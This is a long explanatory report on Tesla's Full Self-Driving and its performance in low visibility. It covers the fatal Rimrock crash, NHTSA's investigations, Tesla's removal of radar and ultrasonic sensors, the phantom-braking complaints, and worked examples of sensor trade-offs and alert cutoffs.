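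Carscoops suggests that a car with lidar could have alerted the driver to the obstruction. Lidar supplies its own light, so it could plausibly have detected a vehicle in the lane despite the glare. But it can't detect a vehicle around a bend, and a driver responding to its alert would still need 133 metres to stop in the example. If the car instead braked automatically, starting half a second after detecting the 4Runner, it could stop from 65 mph in about 75 metres. Most of the possible benefit of a second sensor therefore depends on letting it trigger the brakes as well as warn the driver.

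The Autopilot crashes are a reason for caution about radar. NHTSA analyzed crashes from January 2018 onward and found late or absent evasive action "across all Tesla hardware versions". Tesla didn't start dropping radar until 2021, so many of those cars presumably had one. The car at Rimrock, a 2021 Model Y, might have had one too, since it could have been built before or after the change. But a radar left in the car would not have helped unless the software used it.

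### Tesla's crash report and the update

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of a crash, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rules. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), which opened the audit of Tesla's late reports, lists more than 100 of them. It includes report 7181, probably the one on the California dust-storm crash, but not the Rimrock report.

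The police report doesn't mention FSD, so Tesla may have learned late that it was involved. But Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* states that Story's family sued Tesla in 2023. If so, Tesla probably knew of the crash months before it filed its own report. The year of the lawsuit is uncertain, because Story died less than five weeks before the end of 2023 and the article may have repeated the year of the crash.

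On June 28, the day after filing the report, Tesla started work on an update to the system that detects degraded camera vision. NHTSA lists the two dates together but does not say that the report prompted the work. The timing makes a connection likely, though by then Tesla cars using FSD had been in at least three other low-visibility crashes, and the update may have been a response to all of them. NHTSA has not said whether Rimrock is one of the three crashes that Tesla thought the update might have affected.

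### The lawsuit and settlement

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the case had settled, in an article that also appeared in Transport Topics as *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Neither side disclosed the terms. The daughter's lawyer, Dustin Birch, said she was "happy to put this behind her". A lawyer for Tesla did not respond to requests for comment.

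Because of the settlement, no jury will decide how to divide the blame between the driver and Tesla. A trial might also have put the car's logs and alert history on the public record. Electrek points to a Florida lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The jury found Tesla 33 percent liable, and the judgment was $243 million. That outcome gave Tesla a reason to avoid another trial, but companies also settle cases they expect to win, so the Arizona settlement is weak evidence about what caused the crash.

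The settlement doesn't restrict NHTSA, however. In the letter of July 2, 2026, less than a week after news of the settlement, NHTSA asked Tesla for the logs and alert history of the crashes under investigation, including the one that killed Story.

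## Tesla's removal of radar and ultrasonic sensors, and the sudden-braking complaints that followed

The car in the Rimrock crash was a 2021 Model Y, and Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model Y that year. In 2016, Tesla had promoted radar for detecting objects through fog and dust, two of the conditions that NHTSA is now investigating.

### The original sensors

Tesla added a forward-facing radar to all its cars in October 2014, according to its blog post *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016). At first the radar only supplemented the cameras. In the post, Tesla announced software that would let radar act as a "primary control sensor", so the car could respond to a radar detection without waiting for a camera to confirm it.

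Tesla had previously been wary of relying on radar for braking. FenderBender's *Tesla to Use Radar for Braking* (2016) explained that radar detects people, wood and painted plastic less easily than a camera does, while something as small as a soda can may reflect like a much larger object and make the car brake unnecessarily. The new software got six times as many radar objects from the same hardware and used them to build a three-dimensional picture.

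In October 2016, Tesla began building every car with eight cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and a forward radar. It said this was all the hardware full self-driving would need. Automotive Fleet's *Tesla Production Adds Self-Driving Hardware* (2016) quotes Tesla as saying the radar worked on a "redundant wavelength" that could penetrate heavy rain, fog and dust. A redundant sensor can still supply data when another fails.

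### Radar: 2021 and 2022

In May 2021, Tesla reversed course and began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, calling the camera-only system Tesla Vision. Tesla said it made the change because people drive by sight and radar data would only make the camera data less clear.

At first, Autosteer, the Autopilot feature that keeps the car in its lane, would work only up to 75 mph in cars without radar and would leave a longer minimum gap to the car in front, according to Tesla's notice, which Electrek reproduced. Cars with radar could use it up to 90 mph. Tesla also warned that two features might be off at delivery: Smart Summon, which brings the car to its owner across a parking lot, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* reported that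 the company promised to start restoring both within weeks through software updates.

Tesla soon raised the speed limit to 80 mph and, in May 2022, to 85 mph, still 5 mph below the limit for cars with radar, as Electrek noted. The longer following distance was still in force then, according to Tesla North (2022). Both restrictions suggest that Tesla initially trusted the cameras' estimates of distance and closing speed less than radar's direct measurements.

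According to Motor Authority, Tesla also dropped radar from North American Model S and Model X cars in mid-February 2022, but kept it in cars for other regions until deciding to switch them too. Tesla's current Autopilot page lists Model 3 and Model Y cars for Europe and the Middle East as having no radar.

Tesla also stopped using the radars in cars it had already sold. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the company began disabling them soon after the May 2021 announcement. Some cars seem to have kept using theirs much longer. In September 2022 the owner of a 2021 Model 3 wrote in a complaint to NHTSA (2022) that a recent software version had disabled the radar.

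### Safety ratings after the change

After the May 2021 announcement, NHTSA changed its website's pages for the Model 3 and Model Y to say that several active safety features were not standard on cars built after April 27, 2021. Electrek pointed out that Tesla had mentioned limits on Autosteer and Smart Summon but had not mentioned forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking. The new listing caused confusion over whether the cars had lost those features, but it was an administrative change and not the result of a failed test.

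The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded group that crash-tests and rates cars, also had questions about the camera-only system but was satisfied after testing the cars, InsideEVs reported in early 2022. Later that year, Tesla wrote that the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y had kept or improved their active-safety ratings in the United States and Europe, and that they braked automatically for pedestrians better than the radar-equipped cars. The Model Y also received the highest safety-assistance score from ANCAP, the Australasian car-rating body, in 2022, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*.

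These results are good evidence that cars without radar are not generally worse at emergency braking. But rating bodies normally test with dummy cars and pedestrians on a dry track, in clear air. A camera can do very well in these tests and still fail when it faces a low sun or a dust cloud.

### Ultrasonic sensors: from October 2022

Tesla announced on October 4, 2022 (Electrek, 2022) that it would also drop the ultrasonic sensors. It started with the Model 3 and Model Y and planned to follow with the Model S and Model X in 2023. It replaced the sensors with an "occupancy network", software already running in FSD Beta that estimates from camera images which parts of the space around the car contain something solid.

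The replacement wasn't ready for every job. Tesla's notice listed four functions that would be limited or missing on new cars "for a short period of time":

- Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects below 5 mph
- Autopark, which steers the car into a parking space
- Summon, which moves the car forwards or backwards by phone
- Smart Summon

Tesla said it would restore each feature when the camera version performed as well as the old one. A commenter on the Tesla Motors Club forum complained that the change removed most of what buyers were getting from Enhanced Autopilot, a paid package.

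In early 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Actually Smart Summon, the successor to Smart Summon. The agency closed the case in April 2026 after finding about 100 crashes, mostly minor and at low speed, with no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The case covered nearly 2.6 million cars, many of them probably built with ultrasonic sensors, so the crash count is a poor measure of the effect of removing those sensors.

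Removing the short-range ultrasonic sensors has little bearing on the fog and glare crashes. But as with radar, Tesla removed them before its camera software could do everything they had done, and customers went without some functions in the meantime.

### The high-resolution radar

Tesla did not give up on radar entirely. Around the time the company removed it in 2021, Elon Musk said his main frustration was the quality of the existing radar, and that a high-resolution unit would improve Tesla's driver-assistance systems. According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, cars with Hardware 4, then Tesla's newest computer, had such a radar in 2023. Tesla fitted the radar to some Model S and Model X cars.

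Musk made the same concession in private messages that Electrek's editor later published. "Vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision," Musk wrote, but he said no such radar existed, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*. The editor replied with examples of existing ones, and Musk didn't respond to that part.

By March 2026, NHTSA (2026) was describing FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, with no exception for the Model S or Model X. FSD therefore does not use any high-resolution radar still on those cars.

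Tesla's case for using cameras alone has a gap. In 2021, Musk objected to a particular radar with poor resolution. A trial of the better radar on Tesla's own cars could have shown whether his objection applied to radar in general, but Tesla has published no results from such a trial.

### The engineers' warnings

In March 2023 the Washington Post published Faiz Siddiqui's investigation *How Elon Musk knocked Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' off course*. Some Tesla engineers were "aghast" at Musk's plan to remove radar, according to former employees who spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. The engineers asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it. They warned that without radar the cars would make basic perception errors, which could lead to crashes, when raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras. Musk overruled them. *Revisiting the cutting edge world of Tesla*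 (2023), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, reproduces long extracts from the article.

NHTSA now associates the Rimrock crash with bright sunlight, so the engineers' warning looks prescient. However, they based it on how cameras fail, and the Post didn't report any test in which they had measured the effect of removing radar. Autoblog (2023) reported that Musk was motivated partly by making the car cheaper, but saving money on a sensor doesn't prove that the sensor was needed.

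The Post also reported that crashes, near misses and other mistakes increased after the change, citing nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. But Tesla expanded FSD testing from thousands of drivers to tens of thousands during the same period, which would have produced more incidents even if the software had performed no worse per mile.

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told the Post that the loss of radar was a big cause of the cars' trouble, though not the only one. She said radar had provided a check on error-prone computer vision. Cummings had criticised Tesla before and had stepped aside from Tesla matters at the agency.

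Tesla has publicly answered such criticism by citing its safety ratings and its confidence that camera software would keep improving. In the private messages, Musk went further and argued that adding ordinary radar to good cameras makes a car less safe because it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. If he was right, removing radar should have reduced how often cars braked for no reason, but federal investigators were soon examining whether this was happening more often.

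### The sudden-braking investigation

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" when a car slows sharply on an open road with nothing in front of it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the problem, PE22002, on February 16, 2022. It covered Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, initially estimated at 416,000. In its opening document, NHTSA (2022) counted 354 complaints over the previous nine months. Some drivers reported that the braking had happened repeatedly on a single drive.

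Tesla began delivering cars without radar almost exactly nine months before February 2022, but the complaints didn't arrive evenly over that period. The counts below come from a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), and the monthly averages are calculated from those counts.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months up to about October 2021 | 34 | 1.5 |
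| The next three months | 107 | 36 |
| Two weeks after the Post's article of early February 2022 | About 250 | About 540 |

The first row includes well over a year when Tesla still sold these models with radar, so cars with radar probably also braked without cause. The rate then rose more than twentyfold, but the rise began in November 2021, six months after Tesla began removing radar.

The delay may be partly because it took time for enough camera-only cars to reach the road, but a recall in late October fits the date better. Tesla had recalled a version of FSD because a software update had caused false alarms in the automatic emergency-braking system, according to the Post's first report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That update may have been part of a wider problem with Tesla's software that autumn. Owners also learned from the recall that phantom braking was a known fault,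 which would have prompted some of them to report incidents they had previously dismissed.

The last row mostly reflects publicity, since nothing about the cars could have made them fifteen times more likely to brake suddenly in the two weeks after a newspaper article. The number of complaints kept growing after NHTSA opened its case and had reached 758 by May 4, when NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first list of questions. By then Tesla had released two software updates meant to reduce the sudden braking.

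### The closing of the case

NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, after more than four years, without asking Tesla to do anything. By then it covered 695,000 cars, presumably because Tesla kept building 2022 models after the case opened.

NHTSA had received 1,182 reports directly, and Tesla had supplied 25,731. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900. Tesla had received about 22 times as many complaints as the government, so the public figures from 2022 had covered only a small part of the problem.

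A typical complaint described a car at highway speed losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, roughly half that of the emergency braking in the Rimrock example. Many drivers reported that the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

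NHTSA gave several reasons for closing the case:

- It had identified no collisions, injuries or deaths.
- The braking did not shorten the gap to the vehicle behind by enough to cause a collision.
- Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.
- Tesla had released firmware updates in February and March 2022, versions 2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17, that targeted the parts of the software affecting unexpected deceleration.

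The absence of crashes is the strongest of these. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. With 25,900 reports, the crash risk is therefore probably below about one in 8,600 per reported incident. This estimate assumes that any crash caused by phantom braking would have appeared in the reports. The Post found at least one complaint in 2022 that mentioned an injury, but NHTSA's tables list no injuries, and the agency doesn't explain the difference.

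The agency's argument about the following vehicle holds in ordinary traffic but depends on how closely people follow. At 65 mph, a driver two seconds behind has about 58 metres of room. If the Tesla loses 15 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres, and by another 7 metres for each further second the Tesla stays at the lower speed. A tailgater half a second behind has less than 15 metres and would hit the Tesla after about three seconds unless the tailgater reacts or the Tesla's driver accelerates.

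Complaints fell to three in six months across 695,000 cars, which is hard to explain unless the software improved. But the improvement may have been proportionally smaller than the drop in complaints, because publicity had inflated the earlier numbers and owners may have stopped reporting sudden braking once they had learned to expect it.

NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect. It had judged the hazard to drivers to be low.

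### Did radar cause the false braking?

NHTSA connected the case to radar in one sentence of its closing document. It wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Given the subject of the investigation, this probably means that unexpected braking became more common around then, but NHTSA doesn't state the size or direction of the effect. The underlying data may never become public, because Tesla (2024) asked the agency to keep the relevant parts of its final response confidential "in perpetuity".

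Some of the Post's sources went further and blamed the lack of radar for the jump in phantom braking, Gizmodo Australia reported. The owner who complained in September 2022 reached the same conclusion from one car. The Model 3 braked at full power on an empty stretch of Interstate 5, in sunshine, with mirages on the road surface, and the owner wrote that earlier software using the radar had never done this. This is one person's recollection, and the newer software must have differed in other ways too. An emergency-braking alert also sounded, which suggests that automatic emergency braking was involved. NHTSA treated that system as separate from the defect by the time it closed the case.

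Tesla could still be right that the radar it had been using caused false braking. A second sensor can increase or reduce false braking, depending on the rule for combining its readings with the first sensor's. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera and a radar each miss 2 percent of real obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of clear-road situations, and that their errors are unrelated.

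| When the car brakes | Real obstacles missed | False alarms on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something (no radar) | 2% | 1% |
| Both sensors detect something | 3.96% | 0.01% |
| Either sensor detects something | 0.04% | 1.99% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree before braking nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles the misses. Letting either one trigger the brakes has the opposite effect. Tesla moved towards the second rule in 2016, when it let the car act on radar without confirmation from a camera. This would have exposed drivers to the false echoes that the company had earlier worried about. Real software weighs the evidence in more complicated ways, and the errors of real sensors are partly related, but the basic trade-off remains. Tesla could therefore have reduced false braking by changing the rule while keeping the radar.

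The investigation showed that cameras can cause plenty of phantom braking without radar. Many of the complaints mention sunshine and shadows, which are a problem for image recognition but don't affect radar echoes. If radar had been the main cause of phantom braking, complaints should have fallen fairly soon after its removal, but they rose within the year. The later decline in complaints is more favourable to Tesla, since it suggests that camera-only software can eventually reduce phantom braking to a level that few owners bother to report.

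NHTSA did not compare cars that used radar with cars that didn't, so it did not settle whether removing radar caused the sudden braking. Its second set of questions asked Tesla for data on "peer vehicles", defined as Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2023 and 2024 (NHTSA, 2024). Tesla had also built these cars without radar for the American market, so the data could show only whether newer camera-only cars behaved better than older ones. The 2021 cars that Tesla built before the end of April, while their radars were still in use, would have been a better comparison group.

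### Missed hazards

NHTSA narrowed the scope of its investigation over time. In May 2022, the alleged defect included "missed emergency braking activations", which would have covered a car that failed to brake for a real obstacle. In a July 2024 letter, NHTSA limited the definition to false warnings and unnecessary braking. The letter also asked for the speed and deceleration in 148 video clips that an earlier analysis had classed as false slowdowns.

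That leaves the engineers' main warning untested, because they worried that cameras would miss real objects. Reducing false braking can make such misses more common. If Tesla changed the software to require stronger evidence before slowing the car, it may also have made the car slower to respond to a faint shape in fog. Teaching the software to recognise shadows better could instead have reduced both errors. NHTSA doesn't describe how the 2022 updates worked.

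Complaints are also a poor way to find hazards that the software missed. Drivers notice false slowdowns, but a driver who brakes in time for a stopped truck may never learn that the software had missed it.

The evidence on missed hazards therefore comes from NHTSA's crash investigations, including the low-visibility crashes in which FSD wasn't tracking the vehicle ahead. In its earlier Autopilot investigation, NHTSA identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Neither finding separates cars that were using radar from those that weren't.

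A direct test would replay the same drives with and without the radar data and count both kinds of error in clear air and in glare, fog and dust. Tesla may have the recordings to do this, since its cars carried both cameras and radar for years. On July 2, 2026, three days after closing the phantom-braking case, NHTSA asked Tesla for the test records behind an internal document about radar.

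## How Tesla's software is meant to notice that its cameras cannot see

Tesla has said little publicly about how its degradation detection system works. NHTSA's July 2026 letter is more informative, because the agency wrote its questions after reading some of Tesla's internal documents.

### From the camera image to the driver's response

For a warning to work, a camera has to record an image, and software has to recognise that something is impairing the view and decide whether FSD should stay engaged. The car then has to alert the driver, who has to take over in time.

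For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise the obscurity after it comes into view, and then for separate times to the decision, the alert and the disengagement. The agency also asked how the software recognises the problem, for example through confidence scores or sensor-status monitoring, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

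In the earlier braking example, a driver at 65 mph needed an alert 4.6 seconds before reaching an obstacle. If the software takes one second to recognise glare and another half-second to issue the alert, the glare has to begin at least 6.1 seconds, or about 177 metres, before the obstacle.

Some of the delay may be deliberate. Since late 2024, FSD has processed 36 full-resolution frames per second on Tesla's newer computer, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024). If the software waited for 18 impaired frames in a row before alerting the driver, it would ignore a flash of sun between trees, but it would also delay every real warning by half a second.

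FSD could also slow down while staying engaged. Tesla once added a feature to Autopilot that capped the car's top speed when it detected low visibility, as Cappo reported in *Tesla Autopilot Will Now Limit Top Speed When Driving Through Inclement Weather*. In the example, slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts the distance the quicker driver needs from 133 metres to 79, which could make up for a late alert. The risk is phantom braking if the car slows for fog that isn't there. NHTSA asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking linked to poor visibility, and whether any made the software miss more real cases.

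FSD has a separate set of warnings for drivers who stop paying attention. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier for European regulators, describes warnings that escalate to "Take Over Immediately", after which the car slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. These warnings depend on the driver's behaviour, not the state of the cameras, so an attentive driver in thick fog would not trigger them.

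### The components NHTSA names

NHTSA's letter identifies two pieces of detection software, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, the agency asked how many images Tesla used for training and testing, and how many of them showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the cutoff point and the number of correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct all-clears.

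These questions suggest that both components are classifiers. Such a classifier learns from labelled images how to score new ones, and the car treats the view as degraded if the score passes the cutoff.

The Legacy Vision Failsafe appears from its name to be the older component, perhaps the original from 2021. NHTSA asked whether each car in the crashes had the Ranker installed, so the Ranker may be the update that Tesla began developing in June 2024 and thought may have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has not confirmed this.

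In machine learning, a ranker is usually a model that puts examples in order. One way to train it is to show people pairs of images and ask which is worse in each, which is easier to judge than whether a single image is too foggy to drive in. If the model gives two images scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, a common formula for the probability that the first is worse is 1/(1 + e^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂)). If the first score is higher by 2, the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's answers. Tesla has not said whether its Ranker works this way. If it does, Tesla would still have to choose how bad an image must be to trigger an alert.

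In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether Tesla adjusted the failsafes' cutoffs because of the Direct Photon-Count Capability, which changes the camera data that FSD receives. If the new data let FSD see better in glare, Tesla could reasonably allow the car to continue in conditions that used to trigger an alert. But if the improvement is smaller than Tesla believes, the same adjustment would remove alerts that drivers need.

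Not Tesla App's *2024.45.25.15 (FSD 12.6.1) Official Tesla Release Notes* lists a feature called Camera Visibility Detection in an update that included FSD 12.6.1. NHTSA does not ask about it by name, and it may have nothing to do with either failsafe.

### Why a network has trouble detecting its own blindness

A neural network trained to find vehicles produces an answer for every image, even if the image contains too little information. Typically, it calculates a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the answers. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the scores.

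Suppose a network gives a clear image scores of 14 for "empty road", 11 for "vehicle" and 10 for "debris". These scores convert to probabilities of about 94, 5 and 2 percent. In a murky image, the evidence for all three is much weaker and the scores are 4, 1 and 0, but the probabilities are exactly the same. The network is 94 percent confident that the road is empty in both cases, so its confidence alone can't show how weak the evidence was in the murky image.

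Engineers call an image unlike those in the training data "out-of-distribution" and have several ways to detect one. Software can examine the raw scores before the conversion, compare the network's internal activity with its usual pattern, or run several networks and check whether they disagree. These methods work best when an image is very different from the training data. Light fog is harder to detect because most of the picture still looks normal.

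Another approach is to train a separate detector on examples of known problems. Dirt on a lens is relatively easy to detect because it stays in the same place in the picture while the road moves past. Glare shifts as the car turns. Fog hides distant objects first, so the road near the car may still look clear when a stopped vehicle 130 metres away is no longer visible.

A hidden vehicle may leave no trace in the image, but there can be indirect clues. Lane markings might end too soon, or a vehicle the software was tracking might vanish without leaving the lane. The second clue would be missing if the software had never detected the vehicle, which may have happened in some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

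Training a detector also requires someone to decide which images count as degraded. An image that looks terrible to a person can still contain enough information for the network, and one that looks fine can contain too little. Labeling the moments when the driving software was wrong would be more useful, but Tesla needs an independent record of what was on the road to do that.

Tesla reports in *Article 39* that cars covered nearly 2 billion miles on FSD in 2025, which is about 3 billion minutes at an assumed average of 40 mph. If one minute in a thousand involved degraded vision, Tesla would have 3 million such minutes to learn from. But it acknowledges in the same document that it can't currently sort its fleet-wide data directly by weather or lighting, so its difficulty may be in finding the right recordings.

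Ordinary test drives are a slow way to check whether a detector has improved. On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call, an executive said test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, so "you can't easily know whether you're improving or regressing" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*). The executive said Tesla was building simulations to get around this. Simulations of fog or glare are useful only if they reproduce the effects on a real camera.

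### Direct photon counting

Tesla deals with glare mainly by giving FSD data straight from the camera sensor. Each pixel converts incoming light into electrons and outputs a number roughly proportional to how many it has collected. Normally, an image signal processor then turns these numbers into a picture that looks good to people. It brightens shadows, compresses highlights, smooths out noise and often reduces each value to one of 256 levels.

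Direct photon counting appears to mean skipping that processor. The name is a little misleading, because an ordinary camera sensor measures the charge that builds up in each pixel rather than counting individual photons.

Raw sensor data can preserve contrast that image processing removes. To use made-up numbers, suppose the sensor reports values from 0 to 4,095, and a car silhouetted against a low sun has a value of 32, while the road around it has a value of 40. A simple processor that divides each value by 16 and drops the fraction gives both a value of 2, so the car disappears. In the raw data, the road is still 25 percent brighter than the car. Real processors usually preserve more shadow detail than this, so the benefit of raw data would be smaller.

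The raw values also contain noise, because light arrives at random. If a full pixel holds 10,000 electrons, the values of 40 and 32 correspond to about 98 and 78 electrons. The random variation in each count is roughly its square root, which makes the uncertainty in the difference about 13 electrons. The difference is only 20 electrons, so comparing one pixel from the car with one from the road is unreliable. Averaging 100 pixels from each reduces the uncertainty to 1.3 electrons, and the car then stands out. A neural network can learn to do this kind of averaging.

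Raw data cannot help when a pixel is saturated. The pixel in the example reads 4,095 whether the light was enough to produce 10,000 electrons or 50,000. If the sun saturates the whole area around a car, every pixel there has the same value, and no later processing can recover the car's outline.

A shorter exposure can prevent saturation, so many car cameras combine short and long exposures. NHTSA acknowledges in a footnote to its letter that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the sensor. The agency counts only conditions that the car cannot clear as reduced visibility, so Tesla could argue that this excludes glare its cameras correct, though any glare that remains would still count.

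Fog scatters light before it reaches the lens, so the raw data are already low in contrast. Suppose each pixel showing a distant car or its background collects about 5,000 electrons, with an average difference of 2 between the car and the background. The uncertainty in the difference between two pixels is about 100 electrons. To reduce it to 2, the software would have to average 2,500 pixels from the car and as many from the background, and a distant car may not cover that many. Raw data could still help in lighter fog if the processor would otherwise round away a usable difference.

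According to NHTSA's closing summary, Tesla claimed on its April 2025 earnings call to have a breakthrough that "eliminates the degradation" its cameras experience in glare. That claim is too strong, because skipping the processor can eliminate only the losses that the processor causes. It cannot stop the sun from saturating pixels or stray light from scattering in the windscreen. Musk's more modest claim on the call, that the cameras see about as well as people in glare and fog, is possible but needs a direct comparison to support it.

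A good test would be to drive the same cars along the same roads in low sun, process the recordings with and without the image processor, and compare the distances at which FSD first detects each obstacle. NHTSA asked Tesla for all its tests of photon counting in reduced visibility. For each low-visibility crash, it also asked whether photon counting was installed and whether it would have improved the system's response.

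### False alarms and the yellow warning

Poor visibility is rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cars drive for 100,000 minutes on FSD, and the cameras' view is degraded in 100 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the degraded minutes gives 90 correct alerts. If it also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the 99,900 clear minutes, it gives 999 false alerts, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

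For someone who uses FSD for an hour a day, that would mean four or five alerts a week, with a real one every two to three weeks. False alarms would often come in clusters, because the same shadow or patch of sun can last for several minutes.

Tesla can reduce the false alarms by raising the cutoff, but the detector will then miss more real cases. The table compares three illustrative settings over the same 100,000 minutes.

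| Cutoff | Degraded minutes caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Degraded minutes missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1 | 2% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 10 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 40 | 38% |

A car maker has an incentive to choose a higher cutoff or less intrusive alerts to avoid annoying its customers. This could also be safer, because drivers who hear a chime for no reason several times a week may learn to ignore it.

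In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's letter. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had studied how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. It also asked whether drivers can swipe away or turn off any of the visibility alerts. Tesla's reasons are not public, so the false-alarm problem is only a plausible explanation. NHTSA does not give the month, so the change may have come before or after Tesla began updating the detection system that June.

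The softer alert makes sense if it usually appears while the software is still driving well. But drivers who are looking away from the screen are the most likely to miss a silent message, including those who are watching the road as they should. A chime can reach both attentive and distracted drivers. Tesla could use a silent yellow message for mild degradation and keep the red alert and chime for severe cases, if the software could tell the two apart.

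Taking driving conditions into account would reduce false alarms without this sacrifice. Suppose the same medium detector runs only when the car is driving towards a low sun, and 200 out of 1,000 such minutes are degraded. It would give 180 correct alerts and only 8 false ones, so 96 percent of its alerts would be correct. Tesla could therefore use the sun's position or local weather reports to predict when visibility is likely to be poor, and lower the cutoff or make the alert louder at those times.

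### Which cars can receive the fixes

Tesla's older driving computer is called Hardware 3, and the newer one is called Hardware 4 or AI4. FSD 13.2.1, the December 2024 release that introduced full-resolution video, was designed around Hardware 4. It also included "improved camera cleaning", which could help with dirt but not with fog or a low sun. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reported that version 14.3 also went to Hardware 4 cars.

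On Tesla's April 2026 earnings call, Musk said Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving because it had only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the computer can move data in and out of memory. He said Tesla would offer people who had bought FSD either a discounted trade-in or a new computer. If they chose the new computer, he said, "you also need to replace the cameras unfortunately" (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He said Tesla would need small factories in major cities to do the work efficiently, because its service centres would be too slow.

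Musk was answering a question about unsupervised driving and did not say that the older cameras perform worse in glare. The new computer may just need cameras that match its inputs. But if the older sensors saturate more easily, Tesla could not fix that with a software update. NHTSA asked which hardware versions use photon counting, which could use it, and which Tesla plans to give it to.

On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI software, promised a "distilled" version 14 for Hardware 3 by the end of June 2026. In distillation, engineers train a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Elluswamy said the Hardware 3 version would have essentially all the features of the Hardware 4 version. Even with the same features, a smaller network may be less accurate, and the loss may be greater in rare conditions such as dense fog.

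The updated detection system is separate from these FSD releases, and NHTSA also plans to find out which cars are compatible with it. An older car might be able to run a better failsafe even if it can't run the latest driving network.

### FSD 14.3 and version 15

Tesla began releasing FSD 14.3 in early April 2026, about three weeks after NHTSA upgraded its investigation. *Compilation of Tesla FSD V14.3 first drives with "inhuman" reaction times* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the release notes, which describe an improved vision encoder, the part of the network that converts camera images into information about the scene. Tesla wrote that the new encoder improved understanding in "rare and low-visibility scenarios". This could help FSD detect a vehicle in fog, but would not necessarily help it recognise when the fog had become too thick for its cameras.

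Tesla also wrote that FSD now stays in control during temporary "system degradations" and recovers without the driver, to avoid unnecessary disengagements. The term may cover computing faults as well as poor camera views. If it includes brief glare, staying engaged could be safer than suddenly handing control to an unprepared driver. But the driver might not know that the cameras briefly could not see the road, and FSD would have to predict correctly that the problem would be short.

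Tesla does not list a change to the visibility alerts among the improvements in version 14.3. It does list, as an upcoming improvement, driver monitoring that would track the driver's eyes more accurately in variable lighting. That would matter in low sun, when glare may affect the cabin camera as well as the cameras facing the road.

Version 15 reached its first customers on November 21, 2026, and Tesla planned a wider release for December, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). This version has another new vision encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos. Tesla also said the car would choose more suitable speeds in bad weather and avoid deep standing water, according to *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea).

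Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something serious. As Nedelea pointed out, Tesla has not said how far the previous version could drive between such interventions or in what conditions. Even if the figure is right, it may be a poor guide to performance in fog or glare. Suppose 2 of every 100 critical interventions used to happen in poor visibility. If those 2 remained and the other 98 fell to 2, the total would drop from 100 to 4, a 25-fold improvement with no progress in poor visibility. The measure would also leave out any case in which the driver did not realise FSD needed help.

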